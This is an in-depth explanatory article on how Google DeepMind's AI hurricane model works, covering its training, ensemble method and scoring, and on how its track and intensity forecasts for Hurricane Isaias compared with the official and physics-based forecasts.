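Hogsett's answer to the National Weather Service was "a resounding 'no'". He said models are multiplying faster than at any time in his career, so the NHC needs experts who understand the strengths and weaknesses of each. He thought lives and property would be at greater risk without them. Lowry and Hogsett have made their careers in forecasting, so they have an interest in the answer, but they also know better than most people what the work involves.

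Hogsett also advised the public to focus on the official forecast because it was more skillful than any individual model. That advice had long been safe, but Cangialosi and colleagues found that DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts at several lead times in 2025. Forecasters can no longer justify their role by saying that their track is always the most accurate on average. A better justification is that they check the models against each other, keep the forecast steady and decide whom to warn.

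## How the model works and why forecasters call it a black box

Forecasters can weigh models against each other more easily if they know why each made its forecast, but they usually don't know this for DeepMind's hurricane model. Lowry told Meszaros that AI models can seem like a "black box" because forecasters don't know why a forecast turns out right or wrong. McNoldy said it makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable" to depend on correct answers they can't explain.

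Google has published the model's design. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the general weather model, and *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) extends it to hurricanes. Nature published the second paper on August 6, 2026, along with the referees' objections and the researchers' replies (*Peer Review File*, 2026). Google also released the code and the trained networks. Anyone can inspect every number in the networks, but it is very hard to work out what the numbers mean.

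### Training on weather and on storms

The researchers trained the model on three sets of data. The first, ERA5, is a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The researchers used ERA5 data at six-hour intervals from 1979 to January 2018. They then continued the training on the estimates of the atmosphere's state that the Centre uses to start its daily forecasts, beginning with those from 2016. Unlike ERA5, these estimates are ready in time for a live forecast, so the last stage of training resembled real use. The third set, IBTrACS, is an international archive of tropical cyclones that lists each storm's position, maximum wind, central pressure and extent of strong winds.

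The global weather data come to nearly 20 terabytes, while the archive covers fewer than 5,000 storms. In *Peer Review File*, the researchers explain that they trained one network on both because of this difference, so that it could learn how the atmosphere behaves from the weather data and apply that to the storms.

The archive also supplies the storms' recorded strength. The global data understate it because they give one value for each square about 28 km across, which smooths out the narrow ring of strongest wind. Ferran Alet told Lapointe (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning*, that an earlier version of the model was very good at tracks but struggled with intensity. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, took a different approach with the European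 Centre's AI model and corrected its storm intensities after the forecast.

### From two snapshots to 15 days

Each forecast starts from two snapshots of the global atmosphere, taken six hours apart. A snapshot contains the temperature, humidity, vertical motion, two components of the horizontal wind and the height of the pressure surface at 13 levels, plus five values at the surface, including air pressure and sea surface temperature. That makes 83 numbers at each of about a million grid points. The network also receives the latitude and longitude of every point, the shape of the land, the time of day and the time of year.

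From the snapshots for 6 a.m. and noon, the network predicts the weather at 6 p.m. It then uses noon and 6 p.m. to predict midnight, and so on for 60 steps, or 15 days. If Xₜ is the state of the atmosphere after t steps, the probability of a whole forecast is a product of single steps:

p(X₁, …, X₆₀ | X₀, X₋₁) = p(X₁ | X₀, X₋₁) × p(X₂ | X₁, X₀) × … × p(X₆₀ | X₅₉, X₅₈)

An error in one step becomes part of the input to the next. The researchers therefore ended the training with runs of up to eight steps and scored every step, to teach the network to keep its forecasts stable when working from its own output.

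The inputs don't include the NHC's estimate of the storm's current strength, so the network did not receive the figure of 65 mph for Isaias's winds on the afternoon of October 7. Aircraft measurements could affect the forecast only by changing the snapshots or through the later adjustment that produces GDMI.

### How the members come to differ

Every member starts from the same two snapshots, which the model treats as exactly right. The differences come from within the network. At each step, the program draws 32 random numbers for each member and uses them to alter the network's settings slightly:

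θ = θ* + Δε

Here θ* stands for the average settings, ε for the random numbers and Δ for a table, learned in training, of how strongly each random number moves each setting. Members therefore evolve under slightly different rules. The researchers also trained four separate networks, each with about 180 million settings, and divided the members among them as evenly as possible. The random numbers represent the unpredictability of the weather, while the differences among the four networks represent doubt about whether training found the right rules.

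Training rewards a useful spread among the members. For each value, the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and the program compares them with the true value y using a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

score = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

Lower scores are better, and the score is zero if the truth lies between the two forecasts. If both miss on the same side, the score is the distance from the truth to the nearer one, so forecasts of 80 and 90 mph for a 100 mph wind score 10. Both will often miss on the same side if the network's forecasts are always close together, but if they vary too widely, both will sometimes do so by a lot. Over many cases, the network gets its best average score by varying its forecasts as much as the real outcomes vary.

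The program averages these scores over places, heights and variables. Hurricanes cover very little of the globe, so the researchers gave a storm's existence, wind speed and pressure a weight of 10, compared with 0.5 for the height of the pressure surfaces.

This works surprisingly well, given that the score is calculated separately for each value. A million unconnected models, one for each grid point, could all score well and still produce a map that made no sense as weather. Alet and colleagues speculated about the reason in their 2025 preprint. The same 32 random numbers affect the whole globe, so the network can't vary the wind over Florida independently of the wind over Alabama. Learning how places vary together may therefore be the easiest way to score well everywhere. Because this explanation is speculative, even the developers don't fully know why one of the model's basic features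 works.

### How the model gives a track and an intensity

One of the network's output maps shows how likely a cyclone's center is to be near each point. In the training data, each recorded center appears on this map as a smooth bump. Other maps show what the maximum wind, central pressure and extent of strong winds would be if a storm were at that point. A separate tracking program starts from the storm's observed position, follows the bump from one step to the next and reads the values on the other maps at the bump's center.

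The tracking program can matter as much as the network. Google's first version averaged the values around the center, which blurred them. On September 25, 2025, the company replaced it with one that reads the values at the center itself. Alet and colleagues reported in the Nature paper's supplement that the change improved forecasts of intensity noticeably and of storm size greatly, although the network was the same.

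The model's skill at predicting track seems to come mostly from its forecast of the global weather, and its skill at predicting intensity from training on the storm archive. When the researchers applied a conventional tracking program to the model's winds and pressures, the tracks were nearly as good as the model's own, but the intensities were clearly worse.

The storm's predicted strength has no effect on the rest of the forecast. The model's next step would start from the same atmosphere whether Isaias's predicted winds were 90 or 120 mph. One referee objected that the first draft implied the model simulated the core of a storm, when it only estimated the storm's properties from the weather on a coarse grid. The researchers agreed and changed the wording to say that the model "infers" them.

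### Which version forecasters mean

Forecasters use "DeepMind" for several related systems:

| Version | Members | What is different about it |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones, regular ensemble | 50 | About 12 members from each of four networks |
| WeatherNext Cyclones, large ensemble | 1,000 | The same four networks with many more random draws |
| WeatherNext 3 | 64 | Google's newest system, still experimental in September 2026 |

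On September 10, Lowry showed his readers tracks from WeatherNext 3 for two Pacific storms, Lowell and Norbert. He used Weather Lab, the public website where Google posts its forecasts. The company also offers WeatherNext 2, a later update of the hurricane model that went into operation in October 2025, and a small version for researchers without large computers.

A single 15-day forecast takes about a minute on one of Google's AI chips, and the 1,000-member ensemble takes about 20 minutes on 256 of them. A larger ensemble mainly helps with rare outcomes. If an outcome has a 1 percent chance, a 50-member ensemble will miss it about 60 percent of the time, while a 1,000-member ensemble will usually contain about ten examples. A larger ensemble also makes the probabilities steadier. Isaias was still a major hurricane at landfall in 22 percent of the members that Lanza described on October 6.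 With 1,000 independent members, chance alone would typically move that figure by about 1 percentage point, compared with 6 points for 50 members.

Adding ensemble members can't correct an error that they all share. All 1,000 forecasts of Isaias came from the same four networks and the same starting snapshots, so a trough in the wrong place over Texas would have affected every forecast.

### The physics in the starting picture

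Lowry told Meszaros that AI models essentially work only from "the current picture" of the atmosphere and don't use its governing equations. That is accurate for the forecast itself, since the models don't solve equations of motion to get from one snapshot to the next, but producing the current picture takes a great deal of physics.

No instrument measures the whole atmosphere. Satellites, weather balloons, aircraft and ships leave large gaps, and their readings contain errors. Weather centers fill the gaps by data assimilation, which combines the observations with a recent short forecast from a physics-based model. For a single value, the calculation is:

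best estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), where K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_o²)

Here σ_f and σ_o are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. Suppose the short forecast gives a pressure of 1,000 millibars with a typical error of 2, and a ship reports 995 with a typical error of 1. K is then 0.8, and the best estimate is 996. Where there are no observations, the best estimate is the physics-based forecast, adjusted only by the influence of nearby observations.

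The European Centre does this for the whole atmosphere at once. It looks for the starting state from which its physics-based model best matches the observations over several hours (12 for ERA5), without straying too far from the previous forecast. DeepMind's model depends on the result in training and at the start of every forecast. Bryan Norcross told Kearney that the Centre's estimate is the "gold standard" and that most other AI weather models use it too.

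Alet similarly told Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, that physics-based models are "really good at telling us about the past and the present", while AI is better at predicting the future. According to the Nature paper's supplement, the model also benefited from the advances behind the European Centre's own forecasts. It would therefore be a mistake to stop funding physics-based models because of the success with Isaias, at least until AI systems that work directly from observations are as good. Norcross expects developers to work on such systems next.

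### What forecasters can't trace

In *Comparison of AI and NWP Models in Operational Severe Weather Forecasting*, Shi, Hu and colleagues describe AI forecasting as a shift from deduction (reasoning from general laws) to induction (generalizing from past cases).

Forecasters usually measure shear by comparing the wind about a mile up with the wind about 7.5 miles up. If the lower wind blows from the south at 10 mph and the upper wind from the west at 30 mph, the shear is about 32 mph (the square root of 10² + 30²). Shear that strong tilts a hurricane and can let dry air into its core.

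Suppose a forecaster wanted to know on October 8 why a model predicted that Isaias would weaken just before landfall. The American hurricane model HAFS is physics-based and calculates the inner part of a storm on a grid of about 2 km. The forecaster could check its output hour by hour to see whether the shear increased, the storm began to tilt, dry air reached the core and the winds then fell. If the winds fell before the shear increased, something else caused the weakening. Developers could also rerun the forecast with less shear to see how much stronger the storm became.

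DeepMind's model predicts the wind at both of the heights needed to calculate shear, so a forecaster with the full output can see whether the shear increases as the storm weakens, but not whether it caused the weakening. No setting in the network represents shear, and the grid is too coarse to show the storm's core tilting. The network also receives data on the storm's surroundings, the location of every point and the time of year. It might predict weakening because of the shear, or because storms in that part of the Gulf often weakened in October. Either could give the right answer for Isaias, but the second would fail in a year when the shear stayed low.

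The late surge in strength is even harder to explain. Lowry attributed it partly to a deep pool of very warm water. DeepMind's model receives the temperature of the sea surface but not the depth of the warm layer. If it predicted a surge for the right reason, it had to infer the depth of the warm water from other data.

How the model can be so accurate on such a coarse grid is an open research question, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). The small version does well even though its grid squares are 111 km across, wider than the whole core of many hurricanes. This suggests that the weather around a storm reveals more about its future strength than most meteorologists had assumed, but it doesn't show which features of that weather matter.

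### Whether a good record is enough

One reply to the complaint is that forecasters can trust a model that is consistently accurate, even if they can't explain it. The NHC's Philippe Papin used this reasoning during Isaias when he cited GDMI and HCCA's record that year to justify relying on them. Google's researchers argued similarly when referees asked for the complete code, pointing out that the model had run live and had already influenced NHC forecasts.

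Verification can also test the model's probabilities. If storms strengthen rapidly in about 30 percent of the cases where 30 percent of the ensemble members predict it, a forecaster can use that percentage as a probability without knowing what led any member to its prediction.

The model's record is a good reason to give it a large weight in a blend. The record is less helpful when the model disagrees with all the others, because an average over past storms doesn't show whether the model is wrong this time. It is also a weaker guide for unusual weather, such as a storm stronger than any in the training data, and it may not carry over fully to a new version. An explanation of the forecast would help most in these situations, so McNoldy's discomfort is reasonable even if the model has the best record.

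Another reply is that physics-based models aren't fully transparent either. They can't calculate every cloud or gust, so their developers use simplified formulas for anything smaller than a grid square and adjust the settings until the forecasts improve. After discussions with NHC forecasters, Google's researchers told the referees that some of these settings in HAFS were chosen mainly to improve forecasts of intensity rather than track. Some physics-based ensembles vary such settings at random, and the 2025 preprint compares the random numbers in Google's model to that practice.

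The comparison is fair but limited, because a setting in HAFS represents a physical quantity, such as the drag of the sea surface on the wind. If HAFS storms are too weak, its developers have a list of processes to check. The developers of a neural network can change the training data or the score and retrain it, but they can't look up which of its 180 million settings controls the drag.

### Testing whether the forecasts obey physics

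Researchers can test whether a network's forecasts are physically realistic without understanding its settings. One referee worried that the model's forecasts might be accurate at each point but physically inconsistent as a whole, or might drift away from realistic weather over many steps. The researchers responded with several checks. In one, a conventional tracking program, which looks for low pressure at the surface and warm air high above it, found storms in the model's forecasts at nearly the same positions as Google's own tracker, so the model had learned to keep these features of a real hurricane together. The model also predicted combinations of variables well, such as the difference in height between two pressure surfaces, though it was never scored on them in training.

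The checks found some faults. The preprint shows faint honeycomb patterns in forecasts of humidity at high altitude. These patterns match the mesh on which the network does its calculations and have nothing to do with the weather. During development, the researchers compared the amount of fine and coarse detail in a year of one network's forecasts with that in real weather. They found that some of the forecasts were unstable and trained a replacement network.

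These checks show whether the forecasts look like real weather, but not whether they change for the right reasons. To test that, researchers have to alter the starting conditions and see how the forecast changes. A team working with FuXi, a Chinese AI weather model, searched for the small changes that grow fastest in its forecasts of tropical cyclones. The patterns they found reflected the main influences on how the atmosphere moves. That is encouraging, but it may not apply to DeepMind's model, which is a different network with different training.

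The same kind of experiment could address the complaint about Isaias. A researcher could take the snapshots from October 7, weaken the trough over Texas and run DeepMind's model again. If the model has learned how steering works, the storm's path should shift much as it does in a physics-based model that starts from the same altered snapshots. The researcher could also increase the shear over the Gulf, keeping the location and date the same, to see whether the storm weakens. Google released the trained networks in August 2026, so researchers outside the company can run these tests.

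## How much better the track and landfall forecasts were

Forecasters can't say why DeepMind's model sent Isaias toward Florida, but they can measure how close its forecasts came. HurriLab did this for several ensembles, and Lowry published its preliminary results on October 16. They put the models in three groups:

| Rank | Ensembles | Result for the track of Isaias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All current versions of DeepMind's model | Exceptionally good scores at every lead time |
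| 2 | The European and American AI ensembles | Solid scores, well ahead of the physics-based ensembles |
| 3 | The physics-based European IFS and American GFS ensembles | Poor scores, with track errors more than double the five-year average |

The large errors can't be entirely due to the storm being hard to forecast, because the AI ensembles did well on the same storm.

Of the two AI ensembles in second place, the European one began running in July 2025 and the American one in December, so this was the American ensemble's first hurricane season. Both weather centers also run physics-based ensembles. The European Centre starts both of its ensembles from its own estimates of the current weather, so the forecasting method is a likelier explanation than better starting data for its AI ensemble's large lead over its physics-based one. The track forecasts for Isaias were a success for AI models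 in general as well as for Google's.

DeepMind's lead over the other AI ensembles needs a different explanation. Google's model and the European Centre's AI ensemble both start from the Centre's estimate, so Google's advantage over that ensemble probably comes from its network's design or training.

### The fair energy score

HurriLab ranked the ensembles by their fair energy score, which takes account of both the members' errors and how closely they agree. For one forecast of a storm's position at one time, the standard formula is:

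score = (mean distance of the members from the storm) − ½ × (mean distance between two different members)

The score is a distance, and lower is better. Suppose a hurricane comes ashore at a certain point on a straight coast, and three ensembles of three members each had predicted landfalls to the west of it:

| Members' distances from the true point | Mean distance from the truth | Half the mean distance between members | Score |
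|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20 and 40 miles | 20 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 100, 100 and 100 miles | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50, 100 and 150 miles | 100 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

The last two ensembles have the same average error, but the one whose members all predict the same landfall point gets the worse score because it includes no other possible landfall. The other ensemble had a member within 50 miles.

Agreement among ensemble members improves the score when they are near the true point. A large ensemble spread evenly over 100 miles on either side of that point scores about 17, while one spread over only 20 miles on either side scores about 3.

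Lowry took the low scores of DeepMind's model as a sign that it was both confident and accurate. A moderately low score wouldn't show both, since an ensemble whose members all missed by 17 miles would score the same as the wide one centered on the truth. An exceptionally low score is better evidence, because a wide ensemble rarely gets one.

The score is called "fair" because it removes an advantage that large ensembles have in a simpler version. The simpler version averages the distances over all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself, while the fair version leaves those self-pairs out. Their distances are zero, so including them makes the ensemble look less spread out than it is. With three members, self-pairs make up three of the nine pairs, and the ensemble at 0, 20 and 40 miles would score 11.1 instead of 6.7. With 1,000 members, they make up only one pair in a thousand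 and have much less effect.

This makes the near tie among DeepMind's versions less surprising. The 50-member and 1,000-member ensembles come from the same four networks, so they should score about equally on a measure that doesn't depend on ensemble size.

The score also resembles the one Google used to train its model. With two ensemble members, the formulas are the same, except that HurriLab measured distances on a map while Google's program compared single values such as wind speed. The test may therefore favor Google's model, but the physics-based ensembles would have done badly on a simpler test too, since their track errors alone were more than twice the average.

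Track error includes lateness as well as sideways error. Isaias was moving at 19 mph when it came ashore, so a forecast with exactly the right path but a storm six hours behind schedule would have been about 114 miles off at that moment. Some of the physics-based ensembles' track error therefore came from moving the storm too slowly, as well as from shifting it toward Louisiana.

### Where and when the hurricane came ashore

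HurriLab also compared the ensembles on the place and time of landfall, which matter more to people on the coast than an average over the storm's life. DeepMind's model predicted the time more than three days ahead to within a few hours, and its landfall point was the closest to Destin. The physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. The other AI ensembles were also more accurate than the physics-based ones on both place and time.

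"Closest" only ranks the model's forecast against the others, so the model may not have pinpointed Destin three days ahead. The timing result is more impressive in itself, because an error of a few hours over three days is small for any forecast of a storm that had barely formed.

The physics-based ensembles may have gotten the place and time of landfall wrong for the same reason. Early on October 8, Isaias was moving east-northeast at about 9 mph, which took it about 95 miles farther east every 12 hours. A simulated storm that moved too slowly would have been too far west when the winds turned it north, and it would also have reached the coast late. If that happened, the AI models' better forecasts of place and time are partly the same success, and counting them separately gives the models slightly too much credit.

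The landfall point is an estimate. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026), radar showed the center coming ashore near Destin at around 8:30 p.m., at 30.4° north and 86.5° west. Those coordinates are given to a tenth of a degree, which is about 7 miles north to south there and 6 miles east to west. Differences of a few miles between models would therefore mean little, but conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, roughly 200 miles from Destin.

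### How the advantage depended on the rival and the lead time

HurriLab's ranking covers only ensembles, so it doesn't show how DeepMind's model compared with the official forecast, HCCA or the specialized hurricane models, which were more accurate for Isaias than the global physics-based ensembles. NHC specialists would not have issued the European or American ensemble's track unchanged, so DeepMind's lead over those two overstates how much it improved the forecasts the public received.

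On the evening of October 7, about 50 hours before landfall, Lanza gave landfall ranges of Biloxi to Destin for the hurricane models and Mobile Bay to Panama City for Google's model. In a rough comparison using the middle of each range, the hurricane models were about 70 miles too far west and Google's model about 20. That 50-mile advantage is useful, but it is a quarter of the distance between Destin and southeastern Louisiana. Lanza warned that evening that average track errors were still large enough to matter and that the forecast could change again.

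The range continued to shrink. A day ahead, The Eyewall's *Isaias heads for a landfall Friday night* (2026) put landfall between Mobile and Fort Walton Beach, which is just west of Destin. About four hours before landfall, Lanza (2026), in *Isaias clinging to major hurricane intensity approaching the Gulf Coast*, expected the center to arrive very near Destin or Fort Walton Beach at about 8 p.m. At such a short lead time, a forecaster can do nearly as well with simple arithmetic as with the best model. Lanza got the time by dividing the storm's remaining distance, about 90 miles, by its speed, and was half an hour early.

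| Time before landfall | Forecast | Predicted landfall | Position of Destin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 hours | First official range | New Orleans to Panama City Beach | Inside, about 40 miles from the eastern end |
| 50 hours | Specialized hurricane models | Biloxi to Destin | At the eastern end |
| 50 hours | Google's model | Mobile Bay to Panama City | Near the middle |
| 40 hours | Official track | Near Orange Beach, Alabama | About 65 miles east of the track |
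| 24 hours | The Eyewall | Mobile to Fort Walton Beach | A few miles beyond the eastern end |
| 4 hours | Lanza | Very near Destin or Fort Walton Beach | At the predicted place |

Until the last few hours, nearly all of these forecasts were too far west, and only Google's range had Destin near its middle. Blending the forecasts could therefore help only so much, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. An average of the hurricane models' range and Google's would still have been about 45 miles too far west.

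The model's advantage might have been larger at longer lead times. Lowry had reported in September that its advantage for the season was greatest four and five days ahead, but Isaias reached land only 76 hours after the first advisory. It was over land and no longer tropical before anyone could verify a regular four-day forecast.

### The errors of the official forecast

The NHC usually publishes its forecast errors in a final report some months after a storm. Until the Isaias report appears, readers can estimate the errors for that storm from the center's bulletins.

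Philippe Papin's forecast from early on October 8 is a good one to check because he explained which models he relied on. It gave positions for the storm's center at 1 p.m. on Friday, October 9, and at 1 a.m. on Saturday. Isaias made landfall at 8:30 p.m. on Friday, five-eighths of the way between those times. Interpolating in a straight line between the two positions puts the center at about 30.0° north and 87.6° west at that time. That is 66 miles too far west and 26 miles too far south, for a track error of about 71 miles.

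The forecast's lead time was about 44 hours, counting from the start of its cycle. The circle in the NHC's forecast cone has a radius of 89 miles at 60 hours. If the radius grew in proportion to lead time, it would be about 65 miles at 44 hours. An error of 71 miles was a little worse than usual, but much smaller than the physics-based ensembles' errors, which were more than double the average.

Nearly all of the error in the official forecast was in the direction of the track. Papin's forecast had the storm crossing the Alabama coast at about 9:30 p.m., only an hour after the actual landfall. The official timing had been fairly good from the start. The first advisory already pointed to a Friday landfall, as did the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 3* (2026) the next morning. The physics-based ensembles that HurriLab tested had the storm arriving on Saturday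 evening or later.

This suggests that the NHC got most of the AI models' benefit on timing but only part of it on location. A track through the middle of the range Lanza reported for Google's model would have been about 45 miles closer to Destin than Papin's.

Papin's forecast put landfall about 25 miles west of Pensacola, but the hurricane came ashore about 40 miles east of the city, which put Pensacola on the safer side for surge. A weather station near the city still recorded a gust of 100 mph. At Panama City Beach, which was east of the center on either track, a gauge recorded water 5.6 feet above the usual level of the higher daily tide. The official warnings covered both cities, so the error didn't leave either unprepared.

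Papin's forecast was one of 13 that the NHC issued before landfall, and it may have been better or worse than the center's average for the storm. A proper comparison would use GDMI's position from the same cycle instead of the range in Lanza's newsletter.

### How far to trust the ranking

HurriLab's analysis is preliminary because the storm's recorded track is too. The NHC reviews each storm after the season, using data that weren't available at the time, and may revise the recorded positions of the storm's center. These revisions are usually small compared with the distance between Louisiana and Florida. They could change how the versions of DeepMind's model rank, since those were almost tied, but the physics-based ensembles would probably still rank last.

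The small number of forecasts is a bigger problem. The first regular forecast cycle began on the afternoon of October 6, and Isaias was post-tropical by the morning of October 10. If HurriLab, like the NHC, verified forecasts only while the storm was a tropical cyclone, it had about 11 one-day forecasts from a model that ran every six hours, but only about three made three days ahead. Those three started within 12 hours of each other and depended on much the same weather. The most striking result, the landfall time predicted three days ahead, is therefore close to a single success.

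HurriLab's groups contain five systems, counting DeepMind's versions as one. If all five were equally good and their order were random, DeepMind's model would have a one-in-five chance of coming first, and the three AI systems would have a one-in-ten chance of finishing ahead of both physics-based ones. The second chance is actually higher, because AI models that start from similar data tend to be right or wrong together. The size of the gap is better evidence than the order, because equally good ensembles would rarely differ so much, but it still comes from one storm and one weather pattern.

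McNoldy (2026) noted in mid-November, in *A Bittersweet Summary of the Exceptionally Quiet 2026 Hurricane Season*, that Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of the season. The rest of the season therefore can't show whether the same ranking would hold for a hurricane that took a different route.

Another reason for some caution is that a good result for AI models reflects well on Wallace Hogsett's earlier work to bring them into the NHC. But he is well qualified to do the analysis. While still at the center, he explained how forecasters verify models against storm data in the Weather Geeks Podcast episode *The 2025 hurricane models report card*, and discussed the promising results of DeepMind's model that year.

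Hogsett stressed how accurate and consistent the AI models had been for Isaias. HurriLab's scores support him on accuracy. They support him on consistency only in that DeepMind's model did well at every lead time, because they don't measure how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. He has also become more confident in AI models since he was an NHC official, when he told the Miami Herald that they would help but that "we're still in the early stages", and joked that forecasters might need a bigger toolbox.

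His commercial interest matters less because the ranking doesn't depend only on his word. Google publishes its model's forecasts and the NHC publishes the storm's positions, so other researchers can repeat the calculation for DeepMind's model. Michael Brennan agrees that the model had the best track forecast for Isaias.

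## Whether the model was weaker on intensity

Michael Brennan told Meszaros that DeepMind's model led on the track of Isaias but did worse than the NHC's blended forecast on its intensity. The weaker intensity result matters because the model's success on intensity in 2025 had surprised Lowry more than its success on track.

Meszaros's article gives no error figures for either forecast. HurriLab's comparison, as Lowry published it, covers track and landfall but not wind speed. Until the NHC's final report appears, readers can't tell how far behind the model was on intensity, or whether it was behind at every lead time.

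It isn't certain which forecast beat the model. EconoTimes took Brennan to mean the official forecast, but he may have meant HCCA, which according to Local 10 had the smallest intensity errors of the season up to early September. Losing to the official forecast would count less against the model, because the specialists who write that forecast could start from the model's numbers and correct them.

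### What the models predicted for Isaias

Forecasters published many intensity forecasts before landfall, and readers can compare them with the outcome. Lanza reported several on the evening of October 7, about 50 hours before landfall.

| Date | Source | Peak | At landfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Google's 1,000-member ensemble | 55% chance of a major hurricane | 22% chance of a major hurricane |
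| October 6 | Official forecast | – | Category 2 |
| October 7, evening | Google's 1,000-member ensemble | About 75% chance of a major hurricane | About 25% chance of a major hurricane |
| October 7, evening | Google's operational ensemble | 50–60% chance of a major hurricane | – |
| October 7, evening | Most specialized hurricane models | Category 1 or 2 | – |
| October 8, 4 a.m. | Official forecast | 110 mph | – |
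| October 9, morning | HAFS-B, a version of NOAA's hurricane model | 140 mph | Weaker than at peak |
| | **What happened** | **About 120 mph (Category 3)** | **105 mph (Category 2)** |

Google's larger ensemble did well by this record. On October 7 it favored a major hurricane at peak and a weaker storm at the coast, and both happened. Most of the specialized hurricane models underestimated Isaias's peak by at least one category.

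The Brier score, a common way to grade such odds, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 75 percent forecast of something that happened scores 0.0625, as does a 25 percent forecast of something that didn't. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way. But one storm can't show that the odds were right. If the true chance of a major hurricane at landfall had been 50 percent, Isaias would have come ashore as a weaker storm half the time.

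The ensemble slightly underestimated the storm's intensity at landfall. About half of its members forecast a tropical storm or Category 1 hurricane, a quarter forecast a major hurricane, and about a quarter forecast the Category 2 hurricane that arrived. The median forecast was therefore near the boundary between Categories 1 and 2, at roughly 95 mph, or 10 mph too low. That is an ordinary error for a forecast made two days ahead. Google DeepMind puts the model's average error at three days at about 11 knots, or 13 mph.

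Google's two ensembles differed by 15 to 25 percentage points on the probability of a major hurricane. Random variation alone wouldn't usually cause a difference that large, so the two figures may have come from different runs or different versions of the model. Lanza's newsletter doesn't include enough information to tell which.

On the last morning, the NOAA model overestimated Isaias's intensity. Lowry reported that both of its configurations brought the storm to about Category 4, which it never reached. DeepMind's 1,000-member ensemble kept Isaias at or near its peak until a few hours before landfall. That was close to what happened, since Lanza still described a major hurricane about four hours before the center came ashore.

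However, Lowry noted that the models had delayed the weakening in that morning's runs. On October 7 Lanza had expected the weakening to begin on Friday morning, but Isaias was still strengthening then. DeepMind's earlier runs may have weakened the storm too soon, which could have made its intensity forecasts less accurate relative to the NHC's.

### Average error and the chance of a major hurricane

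Brennan's remark and Google's good odds can both be right because they concern different tests. Cangialosi and colleagues define intensity error as the absolute difference between the forecast wind and the recorded wind at the same time. Brennan was probably thinking of an average of such errors. Lanza's percentages are the chances that the wind will reach 111 mph at any point.

In this invented example, the forecast with the larger average error gives the better answer to the second question:

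| Time | Storm | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday noon | 85 mph | 95 mph | 85 mph |
| Thursday midnight | 105 mph | 115 mph | 100 mph |
| Friday noon | 115 mph | 125 mph | 110 mph |
| Friday midnight | 105 mph | 115 mph | 95 mph |
| Average error | | 10 mph | 5 mph |
| Major hurricane at any time? | Yes | Yes | No |

Forecast B has half the error of forecast A, but a mayor who relied on B would not have expected a major hurricane. A mayor who relied on A would have expected one 12 hours early and kept expecting it too long.

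Averaging an ensemble can also hide its strongest winds. Suppose three members each forecast a peak of 120 mph, but at different times, and 90 mph when the other two peak. All three forecast a major hurricane, so the ensemble gives a 100 percent chance of one. But their average is 100 mph at each of those times, which is only Category 2.

GDMI is an ensemble average. On the evening of October 7, Google's larger ensemble gave Isaias a 75 percent chance of becoming a major hurricane. Early the next morning, GDMI was close to Philippe Papin's official forecast of a 110 mph peak, just below major hurricane strength. Averaging would produce this difference, but it may not be the whole explanation because the two forecasts came from different runs.

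HCCA was also close to 110 mph that morning, so all three forecasts were about 10 mph too low at the peak. If the model was clearly weaker on intensity, this was probably in other forecast cycles or at other hours.

The recorded wind is uncertain too. With the usual margin of about 10 percent, the peak of 120 mph could have been between 108 and 132 mph, which spans three hurricane categories. If one forecast was more accurate by only a few mph on a single storm, that lead could disappear when the NHC revises its record.

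### Why strength is harder to predict than position

Broad air currents steer a hurricane, and a global model can represent them well on a coarse grid. Intensity depends much more on the hurricane's small inner core. Moist air spirals in over warm water, rises in the ring of thunderstorms around the eye and releases heat as its vapor condenses. The heat lowers the pressure, which draws in more air. The ring may be only a few tens of miles across, so small changes in its shape can strengthen or weaken the hurricane.

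Warm water favored strengthening in Isaias, while wind shear worked against it. On the evening of October 7, satellite estimates put the shear near the center at about 20 knots, or 23 mph, with much more to the northwest. Lanza expected the storm to move into lighter shear for a day and then meet stronger shear on Friday. Forecasters knew the shear would return, but they had to predict when it would begin to disrupt the core. Lanza expected Isaias to approach land at 15 to 18 mph. At that speed, a six-hour delay in weakening would bring the storm about 100 miles closer to the coast at full strength.

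Isaias strengthened late because it passed over deep warm water. A hurricane's winds stir the sea and usually bring up colder water, which reduces the storm's supply of energy. Where the warm layer is deep, they bring up more warm water instead. On Friday morning, Isaias crossed a deep, warm eddy that had separated from the Loop Current, a warm current that flows through the Gulf. The eddy covered only a small part of the Gulf, so even a model that simulated the storm's core perfectly could have gotten the intensity wrong if its predicted track missed the eddy.

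Errors in track can cause some, but not all, of the errors in intensity. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found only a moderate link between track and intensity errors across ensemble members. A model could easily outperform others on one and not the other.

The hardest cases involve rapid intensification, which the NHC defines as a gain of at least 30 knots (about 35 mph) in 24 hours. Isaias strengthened from 65 mph on the afternoon of October 7 to about 120 mph roughly 40 hours later. That averages 33 mph a day, just under the threshold, but the storm may have exceeded it for part of that time.

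### How training can smooth out a sudden jump

A simple case shows the reason for Lowry's 2025 warning in Local 10 about models trained to minimize errors. Suppose that in certain weather, 70 percent of storms with 80 mph winds stay at 80 mph and the other 30 percent jump to 130 mph. If a network has to give one number and its training penalizes the squared error, its best answer is the average:

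0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 130 = 95 mph

No storm in the example has that wind speed. If the training penalizes the absolute error instead, the best answer is the median, 80 mph. The network doesn't predict the jump in either case.

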